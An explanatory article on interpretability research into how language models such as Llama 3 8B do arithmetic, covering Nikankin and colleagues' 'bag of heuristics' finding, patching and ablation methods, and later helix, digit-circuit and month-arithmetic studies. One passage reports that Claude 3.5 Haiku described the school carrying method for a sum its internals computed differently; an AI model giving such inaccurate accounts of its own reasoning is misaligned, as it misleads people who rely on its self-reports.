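# Yaniv Nikankin and the finding that language models do arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

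## Before October 2024: do language models calculate or remember?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it picks up some arithmetic in the process. Given "226 − 68 =", Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion adjustable numbers (parameters), continues with "158". Nobody programmed a subtraction routine into it, and the output doesn't show how the network arrived at the number. Yaniv Nikankin, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and three co-authors asked whether such models learn a general procedure or memorise their training text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, concludes that the models do neither, and rely on many small rules that jointly favour the right answer.

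Arithmetic is a good test case because the candidate mechanisms are easy to describe and fail in different ways. A model might have learned a procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn at school. It would then do about equally well on every problem in its range, whether or not the problem appeared in its training text. It might instead have memorized a table of answers, in which case it would fail on pairs of numbers it had never seen. Or it might have learned partial regularities, such as that an even number minus an even number is even, or that a number in the 200s minus a number in the 60s lies between 131 and 239. Enough of these together would produce the right answer to most unfamiliar problems, but the model would still make occasional errors that couldn't be traced to a single faulty step.

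A language model's accuracy on arithmetic rarely shows whether it calculates or remembers the answers. Llama 3 8B processes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit. About half a million additions of two such numbers have an answer in the same range, and a model with eight billion parameters could store them all. Outsiders cannot check which of those sums were in the training text. So researchers try to work out what the parts inside the network do, in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

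### Nikankin's earlier work

Nikankin worked on images before studying arithmetic in language models. After a first degree in computer science and a job as a software engineer, Nikankin became a graduate student under Michal Irani at the Weizmann Institute of Science. On a homepage from those years, Nikankin listed a research focus of "memorization and unlearning". Unlearning means removing particular information from a trained network.

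Both papers from that period, published at conferences in 2023, deal with the difference between copying and generalising. In *SinFusion*, Nikankin, Haim and Irani (2022) trained a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on a single image or video. With the standard design, the model only reproduced the crops it had trained on. The researchers suspected that this was because the network processed the whole picture at once, so they removed the parts that let it do so. The altered model produced new variations on the image, and a video version could extend a clip of two or three dozen frames past its end.

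The other paper, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023, with Nikankin among the co-authors), looked for training examples stored in a network's parameters. Theory predicts that, under certain conditions, training drives a classifier's parameters towards a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. The researchers searched for images whose weighted contributions would add up to the trained parameters. From a network trained to sort 500 small photographs into ten classes, they recovered 101 with good quality; with two classes, they recovered 40. The ten-class network also classified 32% of new photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The same parameters both stored examples and generalised from them, which is a reason not to treat "calculate" and "remember" as the only two options.

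Nikankin then began a doctorate at the Technion under Yonatan Belinkov. According to the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, his work aims for language models that people can understand and control. Belinkov had already co-written a study of where arithmetic happens in such models.

### What happens to a sum inside a transformer

Llama 3 8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, the units it reads. "226 − 68 =" becomes four tokens: the two numbers, or operands, the minus sign and the equals sign. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which 32 layers gradually revise. The vector at each token position, as it passes through the layers, is called the residual stream.

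Two kinds of component write to the working state. An attention head copies information from one token position to another, always forwards: a position can read from earlier positions but never from later ones. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) handles one position at a time. It consists of neurons, some 14,000 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the working state with a number, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by that number. Writing h for the activations and v for the output vectors, the layer as a whole adds

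h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

to the working state. After the last layer, the model compares the working state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score per possible next token, and a standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The next token after "226 − 68 =" depends on the working state at the equals sign, so whatever the model extracts from 226 and from 68 has to reach that position first.

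All these steps add to the same running total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a researcher can therefore split the logit of a token such as "158" into direct contributions from each attention head and each neuron. The split leaves out indirect influence, where one component changes what a later one does.

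### Tools for finding the parts that matter

Activation patching also detects indirect influence. A researcher runs the model on one prompt while replacing a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one MLP layer's output replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines which components the test can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out components that track the language and miss those that track the landmark.

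For sums, let r be the right answer to the prompt and r′ the right answer to the prompt that supplies the patch. With 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, these are 158 and 38. P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it. Nikankin and colleagues measure the effect of a patch as

E = ½[(P*(r′) − P(r′))/P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r))/P*(r)]

The fraction with r′ grows when the patch makes the other prompt's answer more likely, and the fraction with r grows when the patch makes the original answer less likely. Suppose a patch raises "38" from 1% to 3% and cuts "158" from 80% to 40%. The fractions are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5. Both changes are relative, so a rise from a very small probability can dominate the score. E is good for ranking components, but it doesn't measure the percentage of the computation each one performs.

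Patching one component at a time can also miss components that matter. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, swapping one changes little, and both look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that compensate when a researcher disables the usual one, and mention a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. Patching components individually would tend to miss a mechanism with many overlapping rules.

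Ablation switches a component off. The simplest way is to set its activity to zero. Researchers might do this to one neuron and check whether the model still answers 226 − 68 with 158. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so this may break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average activity over many prompts. For arithmetic prompts, the average keeps what they all share (a number comes next) and removes what distinguishes 226 − 68 from 21 + 17.

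A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task. To test one, a researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the full model's performance remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, argue that this property is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

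F = (NL(c) − NL(∅))/(NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest logit. The letter c stands for the circuit, M for the intact model and ∅ for the model with every component replaced by its average. If NL is 1 for the intact model, 0.4 with everything averaged out and 0.97 with the circuit restored, F is 0.57/0.6, or 0.95. The circuit would still get the sum wrong, because another token has a higher logit than the correct answer. F measures how close the correct answer's logit comes to the highest one, so it is only a rough proxy for accuracy.

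A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable-looking choices, such as ablating the connections between components instead of the components themselves, could push the score above 100% or below zero. The average also hid wide differences between individual sentences.

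Two other tools read out what the activations contain. One is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover one piece of information from the activations, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling, or which number answers a sum. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned to do the task itself.

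The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's last step, the comparison with the vocabulary, to an earlier state. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. The same step can be applied to a single neuron's output vector to list the tokens whose scores the neuron raises. If a neuron fired after "Nobel Peace" and its output vector gave "Prize" the highest score, its role would be fairly clear. The lens is less useful for a neuron that prepares information for later layers, because its output need not resemble any token.

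### Where the arithmetic happens

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to trace sums through four models. The effect formula E comes from their paper. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and posed the sums as questions in words ("How much is … plus …?"), with numbers up to 300. Three places stood out: the first MLP layer at the operands and, at the last token, attention in the middle layers and the MLP layers around layer 20. They interpreted this as attention carrying the operands and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the later MLP layers turn them into a result.

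A second experiment tested that reading. If the late MLP layers write the result, patching them should matter much less when both prompts have the same result, so the researchers paired questions like 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the late layers' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The other three models showed similar drops. The attention pattern hardly changed, as expected if attention carries the operands. The same late layers accounted for 8.7% of the effect on questions that only required finding a number in the prompt, and 4.2% on factual questions.

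This is good evidence about where the arithmetic happens, but it leaves the mechanism open, because a table of answers, a procedure or a collection of partial rules in those late layers could all produce the same patching results. Stolfo and colleagues also looked at individual "neurons", and found that half of the 400 most influential ones in layer 19 were the same whether the sum used digits or number words. But they counted each coordinate of the layer's output vector as a neuron. Each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons as the formula above defines them, so a simple rule in any one of those neurons would have been hard to see. Researchers had also found exact algorithms for modular addition, but in small networks trained only on that task.

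The phrase "bag of heuristics" had already been used to describe a model that plays a board game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post by jylin, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello from sequences of random legal moves. Earlier work had shown that probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, which suggested that it tracks the game in some orderly way. The post reported that it does so with many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. A move in Othello is legal when the surrounding pieces form one of 1,036 patterns. For about three quarters of those patterns, the post identified a neuron in the later layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or in a group of patterns that allow the same move.

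The causal evidence was weaker. Ablating such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average. Ablation in the last layer raised it by 15%, because neurons there suppress moves. The post presented the bag of heuristics as a "best guess" and did not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it. One commenter doubted that a tidier solution would fit in the model. Working out which pieces a move flips requires knowing which pieces earlier moves flipped, and a transformer cannot feed a finished board from its late layers back into its early ones.

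In Othello, a complete set of pattern detectors would amount to the rules for legal moves, so a big enough bag of heuristics could be right every time. But in arithmetic, as Nikankin and colleagues note, no heuristic is likely to generalise to all possible results.

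## October 2024: how Llama 3 8B answers 226 − 68

Stolfo and colleagues had traced arithmetic to the late MLP layers but had not worked out what happens inside them. Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons in four models: Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, GPT-J, and Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had released copies saved throughout its training. None of the four had extra training on arithmetic. The researchers ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main ones on the other three.

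Every prompt had four tokens, like "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples. The operands ranged from 0 to 300. The answer had to be a single token, which ruled out negative results and anything above about 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. Division meant whole-number division, so the answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11.

For each operator, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit describes how the model reaches correct answers. Most problems in the range qualify, since Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions.

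### From the operands to the equals sign

The first MLP layer processes 226 and 68 separately and adds information about each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and another fires for numbers above 100, such as 226. About 1% of the neurons in this layer are enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high.

Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. Three heads matter for all four operators. Counting from zero, head 21 in layer 16 reads the first operand, head 13 in layer 15 reads the second, and head 2 in layer 2 reads the operator. To check what each head carries, the researchers blocked all attention in earlier layers into the position it reads. Performance didn't change, so the information copied from the position of 68 is about 68 alone, and the model has to combine it with 226 at the equals sign.

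Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. With those heads and all the MLP layers, faithfulness ranges from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction, and the paper gives an average of 0.96. The effect score E can exaggerate changes in very small probabilities, but the same components scored highest when the researchers computed it from logits instead.

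Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates, to find where the answer first appears. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 on. The researchers conclude that the MLP layers from there to the end produce the answer. This fits addition and subtraction well, since their circuits contain no attention heads after layer 16, but it fits multiplication less well, because five of that circuit's 20 heads are in layers 17 to 22 and could also contribute.

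### What the neurons respond to

The researchers next patched each neuron in these late layers separately and found that very few had a large effect. They could keep only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, set the rest to their averages, and still get high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operator. The sets differ between operators, so the model answers 226 − 68 and 226 + 68 with partly different neurons. On average, any two operators have 54% of their combined neurons in common.

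The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands on a square grid. Many of the plots showed easily recognisable patterns. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions, such as 226 − 68, with results between 150 and 180. The logit lens shows that its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another neuron fires for results that end in 8 and raises the logits of numbers with that ending. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons direct heuristics, because they detect a property of the result and promote answers that have it.

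Other neurons respond to only one operand. In the running example, one fires when the second operand is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 above 50. One operand doesn't determine the result, and the output vector of such a neuron often gives high scores to numbers with no obvious connection to its pattern. For example, one addition neuron that fires for small operands gives its highest scores to 922, 169 and 322. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and think they prepare features for later layers, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with the logit lens.

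After looking through the plots, the researchers defined five types of heuristic:

- Range: an operand or the result lies within an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when the first operand is even.
- Digit pattern: an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places. "1.2" stands for a 1 in the hundreds place, a 2 in the units place and anything in between. "Ends in 8" belongs here.
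- Identical operands: both numbers are the same, as in 68 − 68. In subtraction, these neurons have been found to raise "0".
- Multi-result: the neuron raises two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. The researchers defined this type for division only.

An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. For example, about 4,200 subtractions with operands up to 300 fit the heuristic "result between 150 and 180". The procedure took the same number of prompts, choosing those on which the neuron was most active, and counted how many fit the heuristic. If at least 60% did, the neuron got that label. For direct heuristics, the procedure first multiplied the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that its output vector gives to the right answer, so a neuron that fired on the right prompts but promoted the wrong numbers scored badly.

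With this rule, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator received at least one label. The researchers examined the rest by hand and found no clear patterns. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita also applied the rule to neurons that matter for arithmetic in symbols, words and computer code, in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94–100% of those neurons received a label.

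The labels are looser than these percentages make them look. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron with no preference would overlap by about 50% with "first operand is even", and a mild preference would take it past the 60% threshold. That threshold is hard to reach for narrow patterns, such as a particular pair of final digits. Some labels also fail to capture what a neuron does. The ten numbers that one addition neuron promotes most are exactly 250 to 259, but its listed labels are "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and "5 in the tens place". The researchers chose the 60% threshold by estimating errors manually, because they had no set of correct labels to check against. They also acknowledge that the five types reflect patterns people easily see, and that the model may divide up numbers in other ways.

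### How small pushes add up to 158

Only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8: 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for results with a 5 in the tens place would favour 158 over the other two. This last step is only an illustration, because the paper's example for 226 − 68 doesn't include such a neuron, although the addition circuit contains neurons of that kind.

The neurons all add to the logits rather than filtering out candidates one after another, and the number with the highest total is the most likely answer. Suppose every number starts with the same logit, and each of the three neurons adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern. Then 158 gains 3. Twenty other numbers below 1,000 gain 2: 168 and 178, the rest of the 150s, and the nine others that end in 58, such as 258. Softmax turns a lead of 1 into a probability about 2.7 times as high, so 158 would be the most likely single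 answer, but the twenty runners-up together would be about seven times as likely. With ten such neurons for each pattern, 158 would lead by 10 and be about 22,000 times as likely as any one of the runners-up.

Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics a "bag" to mean that no single neuron needs to encode the answer and that the order in which the neurons act doesn't matter much.

### Removing the heuristics

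Activation plots and output vectors show what a neuron could contribute. To test whether the model relies on it, the researchers removed all the neurons with a given label by setting their activations to zero. They then tried the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't. The model had answered all of these prompts correctly beforehand. Averaged over the heuristics, its accuracy afterwards was:

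| Operator | Prompts the heuristic applies to | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy falls most on the prompts where the labels predict it will, and this is clear for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the gap between those prompts and the others is only nine percentage points. Accuracy on the other prompts also falls by 9 to 14 points, so the labels don't capture everything these neurons do. Many neurons have more than one label, and setting neurons to zero can itself reduce accuracy somewhat.

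The model still gets most answers right when a whole heuristic is removed. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their pattern, so removing them doesn't change the answers to those prompts. Several kinds of heuristic also support the right answer to each prompt, so the remaining ones can still give it the highest score.

In a second test, the researchers removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they listed the heuristics that should apply given its operands and correct result. For 226 − 68 the list would include "first operand is even" and "result between 150 and 180". They then removed the neurons that best matched these heuristics. This hurt accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that didn't apply. The same happened in the other three models, most strongly in Llama 3 70B.

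This is the best evidence in the paper that the labels pick out neurons that matter for a particular sum. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the matching neurons were the highest-scoring ones and the others were chosen at random, so part of the difference could come from the matching neurons being more clear-cut. The test also can't show that the neurons are unorganised, because removing the ones that promote 158 would stop the model from answering 158 even if they were parts of a larger procedure. Other researchers examined that possibility in 2025.

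### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B gets about one multiplication in six wrong, and a bag of heuristics could fail in at least two ways. Too few neurons might apply to a given prompt, or enough might apply but fire weakly or give the right answer too little support. The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model got right. The researchers conclude that failures come mainly from weak support for the correct answer.

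A slight average difference among 100 prompts is weak evidence for that. The measure also leaves out the support for wrong answers. A model errs when another number has a higher logit than the correct answer, either because the correct answer gets too little support or because the other number gets too much. If the neurons raised the logit for 168 unusually high, the model could miss 158 even with normal support for 158. Comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit among the wrong answers would have been a more direct test.

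### Training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier, more orderly method late in training. They used Pythia-6.9B because its checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, are public. They started at step 23,000, the first checkpoint they examined where they considered the model's arithmetic good, and then looked at a checkpoint every 10,000 steps until the final one at step 143,000.

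The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. Intermediate checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost that role, but the ones that kept it until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all the heuristics present at each checkpoint.

The researchers then repeated the removal test at every checkpoint, on 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less. If a separate algorithm had been producing the answers early in training, many correct answers should have survived the removal. Nikankin and colleagues call such a mechanism "unlikely" on the project's web page.

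Pythia is a poor model for studying this question, however. Even at the end of training, it answers only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0. Pythia has evidently not learned a reliable procedure for subtracting, so finding none in its earlier checkpoints isn't surprising. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the few sums Pythia gets right depend on neurons of this kind from 23,000 steps onwards. It is unknown whether Llama 3 8B, which gets 96% of subtractions right, developed in the same way.

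### What the researchers concluded

The way a model splits numbers into tokens limits how widely the finding applies. All four models can treat a number like 226 as one unit, whereas people work digit by digit when they add or subtract in columns. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 has to produce the whole answer to 347 + 231, "578", in one step. Gemma 2, a Google model that handles one digit at a time, only has to produce "5" first and can leave the other digits for later steps. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a similar analysis of models that handle single digits might lead to a different conclusion.

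Nikankin and colleagues published the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They describe the mechanism as somewhere between calculating and remembering. They regard each heuristic as memorised, but a rule such as "results between 150 and 180" covers thousands of arithmetic problems.

Because the heuristics appear early and grow stronger during training, the researchers suggest that a model may settle on simple strategies and then overfit to them. They leave open whether regularisation, a family of training techniques that discourage overfitting, would help. They think that activation steering, which adjusts a finished model's activations while it runs, would probably not be enough, and that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to how developers train and design models.

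## 2025 and 2026: are the heuristics parts of an algorithm?

Later studies have mostly confirmed that neurons with simple numerical patterns produce the answers to short sums. The dispute with Nikankin and colleagues is about whether those neurons form an algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't settle this because they labelled neurons one at a time, and a neuron that fires for even results could belong to a loose collection of rules or to a procedure with many parallel parts.

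### Adding on a clock

The main candidate for such a procedure came from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how it works. If numbers wrap around at P, the network represents the number a as an angle, a/P of a full turn. Adding b means turning by a further b/P of a full turn. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 turns it by another 150. The total is 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

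The network then scores every possible answer by how close it is to a + b on the circle. If the sum is 13, 12 and 14 also get high scores because they are next to it. So the network repeats the addition on several circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this procedure in 2023, and it later became known as the Clock algorithm.

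A Fourier feature represents a number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for a fixed period T. With a period of 10, the numbers 8, 68 and 158 share a position, so the feature encodes the last digit. With a period of 2, it encodes whether the number is even or odd. Researchers had already reported Fourier features in language models by 2024. Nikankin and colleagues called this "only a partial view", because many other features and heuristics also contribute to the answers.

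### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use the Clock algorithm too. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Pythia did much better than in the 2024 experiments, which used larger numbers and no instructions in the prompt.

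Their model of how a number a appears in the residual stream is

h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. The first entry of B(a) grows steadily with a while the others trace circles, so together they trace a helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first operand and patched in the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34 with the real activations, 7.21 with the helix's nine-number description of the operand, and 6.13 with a standard nine-number summary of the activations. The standard summary did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5 and for whole-number division by 5. GPT-J probably also represents numbers in some other way for those tasks, which would fit the "partial view"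 remark.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts. When they replaced each neuron's input with an approximation made of straight lines and cosines in a, b and a + b, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

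Many of these neurons would also fit the 2024 labels. A neuron that follows a cosine of period 10 in a + b fires for results with certain last digits, so it would count as a modulo or digit-pattern heuristic. One with a period of 100 fires over a broad interval, like a range heuristic. The two descriptions differ for larger numbers. A neuron with a period of 100 that fires for results between 150 and 180 should also fire between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280, whereas a range heuristic, as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, covers only one interval. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums stop at 198, so their experiments could hardly reveal the difference.

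They are open about what is missing. They show that the model starts with helices for a and b and ends up with one for a + b, but they could not isolate the rotation in between. They suspect that it relies on identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

The helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. This matters for the comparison with the 2024 paper because most of the evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from a Llama model, while the detailed evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J.

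### Rough size, last digit and separate digits

Two other studies from 2025 describe the parts of addition differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a more readable substitute, which they had trained, and traced how the substitute's parts influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two pathways. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5, as if from a memorised table. Together they give 95.

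Lindsey and colleagues call these pathways heuristics, but combining them gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A few imprecise rules can therefore make up a reliable procedure, even one that doesn't resemble the method people learn at school. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1.

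The part that handles 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Swapping it for the part that handles 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This reuse looks more like a general subroutine than a response to familiar sums. However, the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

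Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished between single-digit sums, such as 7 + 1 in the units place. They then ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The output changed to 573, and only the last digit came from the other sum. Across 200 pairs of additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 15% to 33.5%.

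Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit circuits. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is a small set of plots in which a neuron for even results belonged to the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to assign to one group because it depends on two digits.

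The digit groups are also very large. On average, they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that were enough in 2024. The groups also don't carry. When the researchers swapped in a units digit from a sum that carries a 1, the model mostly changed the units digit and left the tens digit alone. Column addition requires carrying, so either another part of the model handles it or the model isn't doing column addition.

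### Shortcuts in multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the other side in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, which a journal published in 2026. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, using 6,480 to 64,800 examples. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits of the longer answers dropped to about 10%, the same as guessing.

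Deng and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much of the input each digit of the answer depends on. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8, and the leading digits of the operands narrow down the first digit considerably. A middle digit depends on several products and their carries. The models learned the digits that have simple shortcuts first, and the others later or not at all. The paper concludes that the models learn a growing set of shortcuts rather than a multiplication algorithm.

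That fits the 2024 claim well, but the task was different. These models had extra training on arithmetic and wrote their answers one digit at a time. The results mainly concern what models learn first from fairly few examples, so they don't rule out that a model with much more practice would learn a more systematic method.

### One adding mechanism for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) makes the most detailed case for an algorithm. It studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the part of the residual stream that carries the sum from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. For months questions that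 the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), 63% of the transfers still gave the correct sum.

Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

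The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output vector works like an arrow on a circle, whose length depends on how strongly the neuron fires. The arrows in a cluster add up to one that points to the remainder when the sum is divided by the cluster's period. A single neuron looks like one of the heuristics from 2024, and the addition is visible only in the cluster as a whole.

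For 6 + 8, the clusters work as follows:

- Period 2: 0 + 0 leaves a remainder of 0, so the sum is even.
- Period 5: 1 + 3 leaves 4.
- Period 10: 6 + 8 is 14, which leaves 4.

The numbers 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on all fit. The period of 20 rules out 4 and 24 but keeps 14 and 34, and the period of 50 then rules out 34. That still leaves 114 and 214, because every period in the list divides 100. The same ambiguity appeared in the experiments, where transferring the sum from the months question also made 114 more likely, and sometimes more likely than 14.

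The circle of period 100 could in principle replace all the others, but 14 and 15 are less than four degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring numbers.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The 28 neurons do worst when both operands are large, and the researchers think they may have missed neurons with longer periods. To make the model answer with a different month, they had to set new positions on the circles and enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. Other information in the model probably also affects the answer when the circles are their normal size.

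### The same neurons in words and code

Naganna and colleagues started from the 2024 bag-of-heuristics account. They found that many of the neurons that matter for "a + b =" also matter when the same sum appears in a word problem or in Python code. For problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

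So the heuristic neurons are not limited to bare four-token prompts. The repair rate is less surprising than it looks, though, because the copied activity came from a run in which the model had already reached the right answer for the same operands. The repair shows that the same neurons supply the answer in each format, but not how they compute it.

The neurons' labels were less stable across formats than their importance. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had identical labels in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operators. Partial matches were much more common. Some of the label changes may come from neurons close to the 60% threshold, but the changes are still a reason not to treat each label as a fixed rule that the neuron carries out.

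### What counts as an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Nikankin and colleagues use it for a single coherent procedure, like column addition, that works for every input in its range. They contrast the model's mistakes with the "theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithmic approach". Kantamneni and Tegmark use it for a describable series of operations on the model's representation of numbers. They count GPT-J's Clock as an algorithm, even though the model gets a fifth of their additions wrong.

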